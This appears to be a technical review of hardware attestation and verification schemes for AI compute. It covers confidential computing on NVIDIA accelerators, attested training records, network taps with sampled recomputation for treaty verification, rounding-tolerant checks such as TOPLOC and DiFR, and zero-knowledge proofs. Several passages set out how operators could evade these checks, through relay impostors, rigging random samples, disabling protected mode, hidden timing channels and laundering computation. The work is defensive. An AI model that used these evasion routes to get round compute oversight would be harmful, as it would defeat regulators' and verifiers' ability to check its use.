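Cloud companies are starting to standardise the combined check. Dittakavi, Xia and Yu (2026), of Microsoft and Intel, drafted a common format for reporting results from TDX machines with NVIDIA accelerators in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

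### Releasing keys to approved machines

The driver sets the ready mark inside the virtual machine, so the mark gives an outside party little control over whoever runs that machine. To have more control, the outside party needs something to withhold, which for a model's owner can be the key to the weights.

The key server in NVIDIA's design holds that key outside the machine. A program in the virtual machine sends the server the evidence about the hardware and software. If the evidence satisfies the owner's policy, the server releases the key into protected memory. The operator can store and copy the encrypted file but cannot use it.

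Mithril and the Future of Life Institute demonstrated what an owner can do with this power. In their scenario, an AI custodian leases a model to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The custodian wants to keep the borrower from reading the weights, reliably measure how much computing the borrower does, and be able to shut the model down. The developers packaged the model in an enclave built with SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates a single program on the CPU. The custodian releases the weights only to software that includes the meter and the off-switch, so the borrower can't remove either and keep the model. This provides some of the enforcement that flexHEG's designers want, without a new chip. The demonstration was not ready for real use because it ran on CPUs, which were too slow, and the developers still had to deal with specific attacks on the hardware.

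### From the virtual machine to the accelerator

The accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data with AES-GCM and places the ciphertext in a shared area called a bounce buffer, which the host can also read. An engine on the accelerator fetches the ciphertext, checks its authentication tag and decrypts the data into a protected region of the accelerator's memory. Results return the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur also describe a faster method for Blackwell that encrypts the PCIe link directly and needs no bounce buffer, but the CPU and firmware must support it too.

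Gu and colleagues report that once a calculating circuit has used the protected region, the chip blocks it from accessing memory outside that region. Data therefore reach the calculation through channels that the attested software controls, which is much of what an interlock would achieve. But those channels use shared keys, so their tags prove nothing to outsiders. Software in the virtual machine has to produce any signature meant for outsiders.

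Models that span several accelerators also send data over NVLink. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA assigned all eight accelerators and the four switches between them to one virtual machine and left NVLink unencrypted. In this mode, attestation covered the switches as well as the accelerators. With Blackwell, NVIDIA encrypts NVLink across up to eight accelerators.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested this on a server with eight Blackwell B300 accelerators. They work at Phala, which sells confidential computing, so they have a commercial interest in the technology, but they also reported its problems. They ran two virtual machines at once, each with two accelerators, and each could see only its own pair. A software bug on the host prevented them from running a workload across all eight.

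Yin and Wang also found that the evidence does not cover Fabric Manager, a program on the host that sets the routes NVLink traffic takes through the switches. A customer can check that the links are working but cannot verify the program or its routes. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested and signing the routes. Until then, customers who use several accelerators must trust the operator with part of the system, which confidential computing is supposed to avoid.

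NVIDIA has since announced a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This would protect the traffic inside the rack that an interlock on the network card cannot reach. But this is still the manufacturer's claim, and it needs independent testing like Yin and Wang's tests of Blackwell.

### What a check at start-up cannot cover

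According to NVIDIA, attestation is "typically a one-time startup event", so individual requests do not have to wait for a new report. However, a later change can go unnoticed. Suppose a server passes on Monday and its approved software loads different weights from disk on Wednesday. The Monday report remains valid, and a new one may look the same. The report's hashes cover the software and firmware but not the weights file, so the approved software has to check the weights itself.

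To check where prompts and training files came from, the attested software also needs rules about which data to accept, and the verifier needs to know that the software's measured code contains those rules. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from the protection it promises.

### Proving who is at the other end of the connection

A valid report may come from a machine other than the one the user is talking to. Suppose a user wants to reach an attested chatbot server, but an impostor answers. The user sends a nonce and asks for a report. The impostor forwards the nonce to a real attested server, receives a valid report and passes it to the user. The chip is genuine, the software is approved and the nonce is fresh, so every check succeeds and the user encrypts the prompt for the impostor.

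To prevent this, the attested program generates the private key for its TLS connection inside the virtual machine. Before the hardware signs the report, the program adds the fingerprint of its TLS certificate to a field reserved for its own data. The user's machine accepts the connection only if

report_data = fingerprint(certificate presented on this connection)

If the impostor presents its own certificate, the fingerprint will not match. If it presents the real server's certificate, it cannot complete the connection because it lacks the private key. The impostor can still pass encrypted packets back and forth, but it cannot read or change them.

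Secret Network Foundation (2026) describes this arrangement in SecretVM, a commercial service whose virtual machines supply an Intel-signed token containing the certificate's fingerprint. Its announcement, a press release, gives no test results, but the cryptographic reasoning is sound as long as the private key stays in the virtual machine. If the operator supplies the key at start-up, or the approved software can export it, an impostor with a copy will pass the check.

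The same problem arises between the virtual machine and its accelerator. Asokan points out in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that a verifier needs to know both that an accelerator is trustworthy and that the CPU used that accelerator. A report from a genuine chip in another building would establish only that the chip is trustworthy.

### From a verified machine to a verified result

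The field that holds the TLS fingerprint can hold the fingerprint of a signing key too. When it starts, the attested program generates a session key pair, with private key sk and public key pk, and the hardware signs

R = Sign(hardware key; hash of the software, H(pk))

After each job, the program signs a statement about its work:

S = Sign(sk; H(code), H(data), H(result))

A verifier checks R once to find out which software holds sk, and then needs only an ordinary signature check for each statement. The hardware's signature certifies which program is running, while the program's signature covers its statements about the job. The weak point is the program, because if it hashes one file and then computes on another, both signatures will still be valid.

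Mithril's open-source tool AICert applies this idea to training. It uses a TPM, a security chip that records hashes of the software a machine loads, to link a model's hash to the hashes of its code and training data. The Future of Life Institute suggests that such proofs could settle copyright questions and show how many passes over the data a developer made, which could reveal whether a training run exceeded a limit on computation.

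*Laminator* (2024) describes a more general system in which a measuring program inside an SGX enclave produces hardware attestations about a model. Asokan, one of its designers, lists four kinds: that a dataset has a certain make-up, that a model was trained on particular data with particular settings, that it achieved a certain score on a test set, and that it gave a certain answer to a query. A verifier can link these attestations by comparing the hashes in them. If the training and test attestations contain the same model hash, they describe the same model. Certificates from outside auditors can cover properties that no program can measure.

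Attesting the make-up of a dataset added only 0.36 to 2.05 per cent to the running time, and attesting training or testing added at most 0.35 per cent. But SGX could handle only small models, such as image classifiers.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended the approach to language models with Intel TDX and an H100. Large datasets were a particular difficulty because they usually stay on disk, outside the protected memory. An operator could replace a record after the program had hashed the file but before training used it. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it and combines the results in a way that does not depend on their order, since training often samples records at random. In one simple construction of this kind, the combined hash is a sum modulo a very large number N:

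H(D) = h(d₁) + h(d₂) + … + h(dₙ) mod N

If the operator replaces a record, the sum changes. Asokan gives the following figures for the extra running time with models such as Llama-3.1-8B:

| Work attested | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset left on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of a dataset | 0.015% | 67.95% |
| Preparing data for training | 0.06% | 62.55% |
| Training | 0.01% | 5.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.09–0.18% | 0.72–1.35% |
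| Testing | 0.12–2.60% | 0.17–10.11% |

The largest overheads are for work that a developer does only once for each dataset. These figures compare well with those for zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a computation was correct without revealing its data or relying on special hardware. Asokan reports that such a proof takes about 13 minutes for one answer from a language model and about 15 minutes for one step of training. Hardware attestation is much more practical, but the user has to trust the hardware.

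Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled their protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and confirmed that it is secure under their assumptions. This is good evidence that the messages are well designed, but it cannot rule out errors in the measuring program or flaws in the chips.

EQTY Lab, a start-up, sells a similar system called Verifiable Compute. Its announcement, *EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Introduce Verifiable Compute AI Framework* (AIwire, 2024), describes a notary that runs in a TDX virtual machine with an H100 or H200. The notary records the data and code used in training and inference and issues certificates that anyone can check in a browser. The software can stop a system that fails a mandatory check.

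In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Tina Morrison of EQTY Lab described a trial on MindEye 2, an AI system for medical imaging. She said the company had verified the model's benchmark results without running the work again or giving the underlying data to an outside auditor. She put the overhead at 10 per cent of the computation. Neither her talk nor the announcement explains how it was measured, so Laminator and its successor offer much better evidence of the overhead of such records. Her claim that the product proves "correctness" also needs qualification, because a signed record can show which code produced a benchmark score without showing that the code is correct.

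### Graphcore's accelerator without a trusted CPU

NVIDIA's scheme depends on the CPU because software on the CPU directs the accelerator throughout the work. Anyone who took over the driver could launch different kernels or feed them different data. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, which removes this dependence through a set of extensions to an accelerator made by the British company Graphcore.

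Graphcore's compiler plans the whole calculation in advance, including every transfer of data inside the accelerator and between it and the host, so the finished program specifies everything the accelerator will do. A security chip on the same board gives the accelerator its identity, signs a report about the program and handles the exchange of keys. Several organisations could train a model together, each checking the report before releasing the key to its own data. The host CPU would carry only encrypted code and data.

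The design had other strengths. Each accelerator had about 900 megabytes of memory on the chip, so data appeared unencrypted only there. The security chip generated its own secret at the end of manufacturing, and the designers assumed that attackers might control the factory. The extensions took up less than 1 per cent of the accelerator's area and slowed training by less than 5 per cent. Training was up to 17 times faster than on a system that relied on AMD's protected CPUs.

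Vaswani and colleagues built ITX into a real chip in 2020 but said that much work remained before production. The security processor was a separate chip, and the links between accelerators were unencrypted, so someone with physical access could attack the connections. They proposed fixing both problems in later hardware. On-chip memory is also limited. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, so holding them entirely on-chip would require about 18 of these accelerators, with many exposed links.

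Unlike ITX, NVIDIA's later Hopper scheme, which Gu and colleagues describe as the first commercial one for GPUs, keeps the CPU's virtual machine in the trusted part of the system. This protects existing GPU programs without changes, but users have to trust more software. ITX shows that the dependence on the CPU is a design choice, though a company would probably have to redesign both the chip and its software to remove it.

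### Depending on NVIDIA

NVIDIA designs the chip, burns in its key, issues the certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the reference measurements. It also operates a verification service, which its *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* presents as the safest way to do the check. A dishonest NVIDIA, or a government able to compel it, could certify a key that had never been inside a chip. Software holding that key could then impersonate an accelerator and sign arbitrary measurements.

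Using a second company's service does not solve this. Intel offers a combined check of the CPU and the accelerator, but it forwards the accelerator's evidence to NVIDIA and includes NVIDIA's verdict in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Three guarantee processors would vote on the same question, but Intel and NVIDIA each vouch for a different part of the machine, so a false report from either may be enough to deceive the user.

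NVIDIA runs its verification service inside an attested enclave, which should help against an intruder or a rogue administrator. Customers can also verify reports locally, although the reference measurements and revocation lists still come from NVIDIA. A stronger argument for NVIDIA's attestation is that anyone who uses the accelerator already has to trust NVIDIA, since the chip processes the data unencrypted. With attestation, a hospital renting a server no longer has to trust the server's operator and doesn't have to trust anyone new, which seems worthwhile. But a state that suspects NVIDIA of cooperating with a rival government would have reason not to use the chip at all, since using it means trusting NVIDIA.

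### Auditing a closed design

An outsider cannot confirm most of the steps above from published designs. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct them by intercepting messages, modifying the open parts of the driver and comparing the results with patents. Even basic facts, such as which security processor handles attestation, were unclear because an NVIDIA talk named one and the patents named another.

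Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall that should hide the chip's control registers from the host. They read all 16 megabytes of the relevant address space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first in normal mode and then in protected mode. In protected mode, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Some of these registers must remain available for ordinary management, but without documentation they could not determine what each one did, and they asked NVIDIA to explain.

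NVIDIA has opened some of its code, including the kernel driver and the attestation tools, and the study shows that independent researchers can find flaws in the rest. That is a reasonable defence for a commercial product, because most security products contain closed parts and improve when outsiders test them. It does not meet the standard set by flexHEG's designers, which is that rival governments could inspect an entire small processor. Publishing the chip's security firmware would narrow the gap without changing the hardware, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the circuits matched the published design.

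### Machines that never attest

A verifier can use attestation to learn what a cooperating machine is running, but an owner can leave the protected mode off. Gu and colleagues describe the mode as a setting stored beside the chip that takes effect after a reset. With the mode off, the accelerator works normally and runs whatever the owner chooses. An owner could attest on Monday, reset the machine and use it for an undeclared training run for the rest of the week. The measurements in the next attestation report would not reveal this, because they describe firmware and settings, not what the chip was used for.

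For many commercial uses, it doesn't matter that the machine's owner can switch off the protected mode, because someone else holds something the owner needs. An owner running leased weights loses the key to them if it switches the mode off, and a customer can refuse to send prompts to a server without a valid attestation report.

A regulator often has no such leverage, because the developer it wants to check already has the weights, the data and the chips. The regulator could require a valid attestation for every training run and every model put on sale, which would make unreported work harder to use openly. But to find an undeclared run, it would need a register of the chips and a record of what each one did between attestations. The attestation scheme provides neither, so the regulator would have to rely on inspections or independent records of the traffic.

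## The case for recording traffic and recomputing samples

A guarantee processor could record what a machine does between attestations, but two rival states would both have to trust the same chip. Cankaya doubts they ever will, and proposes a system that doesn't require a shared trusted chip. Simple devices record hashes of the traffic, and each side later checks random samples on hardware it trusts. Cankaya posted the working paper on the forum LessWrong to invite corrections.

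The system has to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, and Cankaya thinks it should cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. The rules it might enforce include a list of approved models and a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud or help with biological weapons. The hardest violation to detect is using an approved model for forbidden work, because the model, the chips and the amount of computation all look normal. The system therefore keeps evidence of each piece of work instead of only measuring how much computing a site does.

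### What the taps record

The operator first groups the AI chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred. Each pod's only permitted connection to the outside is a monitored network link, which carries prompts, answers, files and administrators' commands. Inside the pod, the chips exchange partial results at full speed, and no device inspects this traffic.

A network tap on this link copies everything that passes. Its circuits have a fixed function, so there is no software for an attacker to replace. The tap recognises where packets begin and end but does not interpret their contents. It hashes each group of packets bᵢ and sends out only the hash and a signature:

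hᵢ = H(bᵢ), Sign(tap's key, hᵢ)

The verifier stores these hashes as commitments. The operator keeps the plaintext and cannot later replace it without causing a mismatch. With a plain hash, however, a verifier who can guess the whole content of a group can confirm the guess by hashing it, so the groups need to be large or include random data from the operator.

Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data. The operator also keeps a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file. The manifest may be false, but the verifier can test it against the plaintext.

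A second device, called an active warden, rewrites packet headers and evens out the packets' timing to remove any messages hidden in either. Researchers at Rice University have built one from a programmable switch. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built one in fixed circuits, which a treaty would probably require.

### Opening a random sample

The evidence stays sealed until the verifier asks for some of it. An audit then takes place in an evaluation environment, a small isolated group of computers inside the operator's own building:

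1. The verifier picks random intervals of hashes and sends the selection in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. The computers hash the plaintext and compare the results with the commitments.
4. They reassemble the packets into prompts, answers and files, and recompute each answer from its prompt and the model's weights.
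5. Screening software checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the use is forbidden.
6. The computers compare their verdicts and release a short result only if they agree.

If nothing is wrong, the result may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the plaintext is missing or does not match its hash, the operator fails the challenge outright. A wrong answer in step 4 could come from a false claim or a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation. If the computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement needs investigating.

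### Splitters, one-way links and cross-checks

The evaluation environment handles the operator's most valuable secrets on machines that the verifier relies on. Cankaya wants at least three sets of computers there, each with different hardware, software and suppliers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each set receives the same input. The only parts that both sides must inspect and accept are simple optical ones.

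One of these is the passive splitter, made by fusing the glass cores of two optical fibres so that light entering one comes out of both. It contains no electronics to program, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the verifier's tap sends out a hash, a splitter gives the operator the same signal. The operator recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic and can see whether the tap sent anything else.

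The one-way link uses an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a sensor. The operator can also put splitters on the link to watch for any signal going the wrong way.

A device could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light. The operator's gateway removes this information by converting the light into an electrical signal and retransmitting it with a new laser and its own timing. Because the gateway could alter the message, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

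Here all the computers must agree, so each side needs only its own machine to be honest, whereas in the majority vote among guarantee processors, two dishonest manufacturers out of three could approve a false result. But any one machine can block a result. It can also leak one bit through whether it fails, and Cankaya would have the parties agree on a maximum number of failures.

A machine simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model, so each side would pair a small trusted computer with a fast, untrusted accelerator. The small computer sends the accelerator the inputs but not the answer that the operator reported. That way, a compromised accelerator cannot just copy the reported answer.

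### Tracing an output back to its inputs

Suppose a pod loads a model, later receives a question and sends back an answer, and the tap hashes all three. If an audit recomputes the same answer from that model and question, the verifier has good evidence of where the answer came from, even though the accelerator never signed anything. If the pod was secretly training another model and sends out its weights, the operator has to explain that file too, and no declared set of inputs will reproduce it.

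Cankaya's principle is that recorded inputs and known activity should explain all, or almost all, outgoing traffic. This covers more than signatures on selected outputs, because an operator could sign only honest answers and send others unsigned. But the recipient learns nothing about an answer's origin when it arrives, and the verifier can establish that origin only if the answer is later sampled.

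The recorded inputs are also incomplete if something was already in the pod's memory when recording began. The verifier could fill all the memory with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it under a time limit. A pod that has kept a hidden model has no room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that this procedure would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks. The time limit must be tight enough to stop the pod from fetching the missing pieces from another machine, and nobody has yet shown that a network device can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's by timing alone.

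### How many challenges are enough

The reasoning is the same as for the guarantee processor's spot checks. If a fraction f of the records is false, k independent random checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 0.1 per cent and k is 3,000, then 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05 and the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of detection. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks work as well for 17 billion records as for a million. For 95 per cent confidence, the verifier needs about 3/f checks.

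The formula limits the share of false records, but even a small share may be a large number of records. Cankaya imagines 200,000 accelerators that answer 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of those is 17 million. If an operator wanted only 1,000 forbidden answers a day, a day's 3,000 checks would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of detecting any of them. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a large covert operation than a few dangerous requests. The formula also assumes that a check never misses. If screening software recognised only half of the forbidden uses it examined, the 95 per cent chance of detection would fall to about 78 per cent.

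As noted earlier, this deters a covert adversary only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the penalty for exposure only has to be slightly larger than the gain. If the operator falsifies 0.01 per cent of the records, 3,000 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding a false one, and the penalty must be nearly four times the gain. Ten such audits would bring the chance of detection back to 95 per cent.

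The operator must commit to the records before anyone draws the sample. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured what can happen when a computer derives the "random" sample from the cheater's own commitments. The cheater can alter the data, see which parts the sample would include, and try again until the sample misses the false ones. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If one sample in 20 missed the fraud, the cheater would need about a quarter of a second on average to find one that did. Cankaya's procedure prevents this because the verifier already holds the hashes when it chooses the sample.

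### Why honest answers may not match

Step 4 of the audit works only if repeating a computation gives the same result, and on accelerators it often doesn't. They round numbers after each operation, so the order of an addition matters. BF16, a common number format in AI, keeps only eight significant binary digits, which means that just above 256 it can represent only even numbers. In this format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again:

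(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

An accelerator splits long sums into parts and then adds the parts together. How it splits them depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it processes at once (the batch size). The resulting differences in the total are usually tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely token. A verifier who compared hashes of the answers would accuse many honest operators of fraud.

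### Checks that allow for rounding

One solution is to compare the parts of the computation that rounding affects least. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest numbers inside a model are the most stable. After every 32 tokens, the operator saves the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time.

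Each stored number has an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For BF16, the check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mean or median difference between mantissas is too large. In 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B, about 99.5 per cent of exponents matched exactly among the 128 largest numbers, compared with 91.5 per cent among all 4,096. Across three models, Ong and colleagues detected every changed model, prompt and number format they tried, with no false alarms.

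*TOPLOC* has also worked in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with help from computers that its developers did not trust. Validators could check the work up to 100 times faster than those computers produced it. They could also check random batches without revealing which ones, and impose penalties for invalid ones, much as Cankaya proposes for states.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the method's fixed thresholds failed to detect subtler changes such as quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save money. They also found that the method cannot show that the model generated the answer, because an operator could write any text, run the correct model over it and submit genuine fingerprints.

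Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. The model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many systems then add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and pick the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same random numbers. The verifier works out which token v it would have picked and measures how far the operator's token t falls short:

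δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_t + T·g_t)

When both picked the same token, δ is zero. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. A wrong model or setting produces more and larger differences, which the verifier can detect by averaging over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models, allowing at most 1 per cent false alarms. They could separate 4-bit quantization from honest work almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting that the model's record of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits instead of 16 typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With Qwen3-30B and a mixture of honest hardware, the basic score did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, but giving more weight to rare, large differences solved this. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and needed two tokens to detect 4-bit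 quantization. Both methods need the model's weights, which the evaluation environment would have but an ordinary customer of a closed model would not. Neither method has been tested with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one.

Later work extends these checks. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares a model's token scores with those of the claimed full-precision version. Its tests included replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also covers fine-tuning. The provider hashes blocks of the work, and the customer recomputes selected blocks, allowing for small rounding differences. However, the recomputation runs in a trusted execution environment, so the method again relies on chip makers, which Cankaya wants to avoid.

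False alarms are a bigger problem for a treaty than for a customer. If the verifier made 3,000 checks a day and accepted a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would get about 30 false alarms a day. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, only about three of those checks would fall on real violations. A rival accused because of a failed check could plausibly blame rounding. A dishonest operator could also hide messages in its choice among the two or three tokens that the check would accept.

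### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this tolerance is unnecessary. Some software lets parallel parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish, and that order is unpredictable. In tests of several model families, this happened only in some programs for models with integer weights. All the other programs gave exactly the same results when run under the same conditions. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs matched, but changing the batch size or type of processor could alter the results.

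The operator would therefore record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and it is a single number. Some newer software gives the same result at every batch size, so an operator who used it would not need to record that number. But a verifier could then no longer tell from the outputs alone whether the operator had processed undeclared requests alongside the declared ones. Cankaya notes that operators could choose, or be obliged, to use software whose results do depend on batch size, so that a verifier can check the batch size.

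The verifier does not need the same chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary CPUs and imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA accelerators. It matched all 71 million intermediate numbers from an A100 for one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and also matched a complete run of the model on that chip. Repeating the work on a different chip without imitating the original is much less informative. When A100 work was rerun on an H100, the verifier could not detect a false batch size, because it changed the results by about as much as the change of chip did.

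This is strong evidence that exact recomputation is possible, but it covers only a small part of what a treaty would need. The program handles dense models, which use all their weights for every token, while most leading models use only some of them. It also does not cover training, where unpredictable additions are more common. With only 100 tokens on an H100, 37.9 per cent of the numbers in one layer differed because NVIDIA's library used a closed program that Cankaya had not modelled.

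The amount of computing needed looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters would occupy about three large CPUs for a day, or at least 30 once the extra work of imitating the chip is included. But that estimate groups the sequences into 50 batches. If a cheater put all the false records into 0.1 per cent of the batches, 50 random batches would have only a 5 per cent chance of including one, far below the 96 per cent that Cankaya calculates for 3,200 independent samples. The verifier could avoid this by taking one sequence from each of 3,200 batches. In Cankaya's tests, the contents of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, so this should take a similar amount of computing.

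Rounding differences can also reveal what equipment an operator used. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that identifies the software and hardware from prompts and answers alone. This helps a verifier test the operator's declared settings, but customers may also learn more about the equipment than the operator wants.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement

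Cankaya hopes that cryptography will eventually make the evaluation environment unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator shows that it knows some secret data w for which

C(x, w) = y

where C is a public computation, x its public input and y its public output. For a language model, w would include the weights. Between rival states, the prompt and answer would also have to be secret, so the proof would need to show that they match the hashes from the tap.

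Making these proofs takes far longer than running the model:

| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens, on one A100 |
| Lim and Yong | TinyLlama-1.1B | About 95 seconds with a context of 8 tokens |
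| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts |

Published accounts disagree about what zkLLM's figure of 803 seconds measures. Ong and colleagues describe it as the time to check a proof, while Cankaya, like Karvonen and colleagues, describes it as the time to make one. Ong and colleagues also multiply it by 2,000 for an answer of 2,000 tokens and arrive at 18 days. Cankaya counts a single pass over the whole answer, which is more reasonable for an audit because the answer already exists.

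On that basis, one accelerator could make about 108 proofs a day. In Cankaya's imagined fleet of 200,000, 100 accelerators set aside for proofs could make nearly 11,000 a day. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many accelerators for the same assurance, if proving time keeps growing only with the square root of model size, which nobody has tested at that scale.

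Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only some parts of each computation. In their 70-billion-parameter test, they always proved the first and last parts and chose three of the other 161 at random. A single false part among those 161 therefore had a 1.9 per cent chance of being selected in each audit, and the verifier would need 160 independent audits to have a 95 per cent chance of selecting it at least once. They do not claim that their system hides the weights, so a rival could not safely use it as it stands.

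Another problem is that these proofs work with whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded fractions. Lim and Yong's whole-number version of TinyLlama predicted the same next token as the ordinary version about 85 per cent of the time, so a valid proof about the whole-number version does not verify an answer from the ordinary one. To do that, a proof would have to include every rounding step, as Cankaya's CPU program does, and nobody knows how much slower that would make it.

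### Objections and replies

The most serious gap is that taps cannot record traffic in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. The design's author acknowledges this and calls it a very important problem, but does not address it because the solutions are more political than technical. The system would need reliable tracking of chips from the factory, much like the register of owners and locations that flexHEG's designers came to think necessary.

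Recomputation also finds violations only after they have happened. Cankaya relies on deterrence and points out that delay also helps the verifier, who can examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to defeat future methods as well as present ones. This is a good reply for violations that build up slowly, such as a long secret training run, but a much weaker one if a single forbidden answer does the damage.

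The operator has to store the plaintext for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Cankaya regards this as a solved engineering problem and cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, which uses 60 devices to copy, timestamp and record its network traffic. The operator could store less by making its network software reproduce the same packets on demand.

Exact recomputation should remove the largest cause of innocent mismatches, but hardware faults and software errors would remain. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms before using it, and to agree on steps for disclosing more data until they can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. Those steps have yet to be worked out, and they matter because an operator that has to reveal more secrets after each fault would have good reason to resist.

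The system depends heavily on physical guarding. Inspectors would have to control who enters, watch the cables and check for radio or sound signals that bypass the taps. Cankaya accepts this as unavoidable, since no seal or casing can be relied on by itself against a state. The aim is to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second, because blocking them completely is unrealistic. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a model of 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 25 years. But the same channel could carry about 60 tokens per second, at 16 bits per token, which is enough for several secret conversations with a model.

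The evaluation environment needs even stricter protection, because a leak of a few bits to the verifier could matter. Cankaya thinks the environment could be as small as three server racks, which guards could watch much more closely than a whole data centre. No one has yet built the complete system or let a hostile team attack it, and the working paper asks security experts to find its mistakes.

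## Can the origin of outside data be established?

A network tap can hash a training file as it enters a pod, and an audit can later repeat the work done with that file, but neither shows where the file came from. The origin of data sent between two checked devices is easy to establish, because encrypted cluster formation ties every message to a known key. But web pages, user prompts and temperature readings usually come from machines without such a key. An intermediary can record a file's arrival time, connection and hash. Establishing anything more about its origin depends on somebody who vouches for the data, such as a publisher, an auditor or a camera maker.

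That may be enough for a hospital that wants to run a published model but fears someone has altered its weights. It is much less useful to a regulator who limits the computation used to produce a model, because the developer chooses the outside data and may have a reason to lie about them.

### Counting computation across many chips

A developer could evade such a limit by passing off the results of one run as outside data for the next, which Petrie and Aarne call laundering. To prevent this, the devices first need an accurate count of the work done inside the system, which they can't get by simply adding up totals.

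In their example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each accelerator keeps a single running total, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000. A's total is then 5,000, although the two accelerators have performed only 3,000 operations, because A has counted its own work twice. The error grows with every further exchange.

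Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each interlock to keep a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's counter to zero. The counter rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the interlock sends data to another accelerator, it puts its entire log in front of them.
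4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If both logs list a session, it keeps the higher count.

If L is the recipient's log and M is the log that arrives, the rule for each session s is

L[s] ← max(L[s], M[s]), and the total is Σ L[s]

B's log now lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. When the log reaches A, the maximum for A is still 2,000, and the total is 3,000. If A then performs another 500 operations and receives an old message that lists A at 2,000, A keeps the newer figure of 2,500. Taking the maximum works because a session's counter never goes down, so the higher figure is always the more recent.

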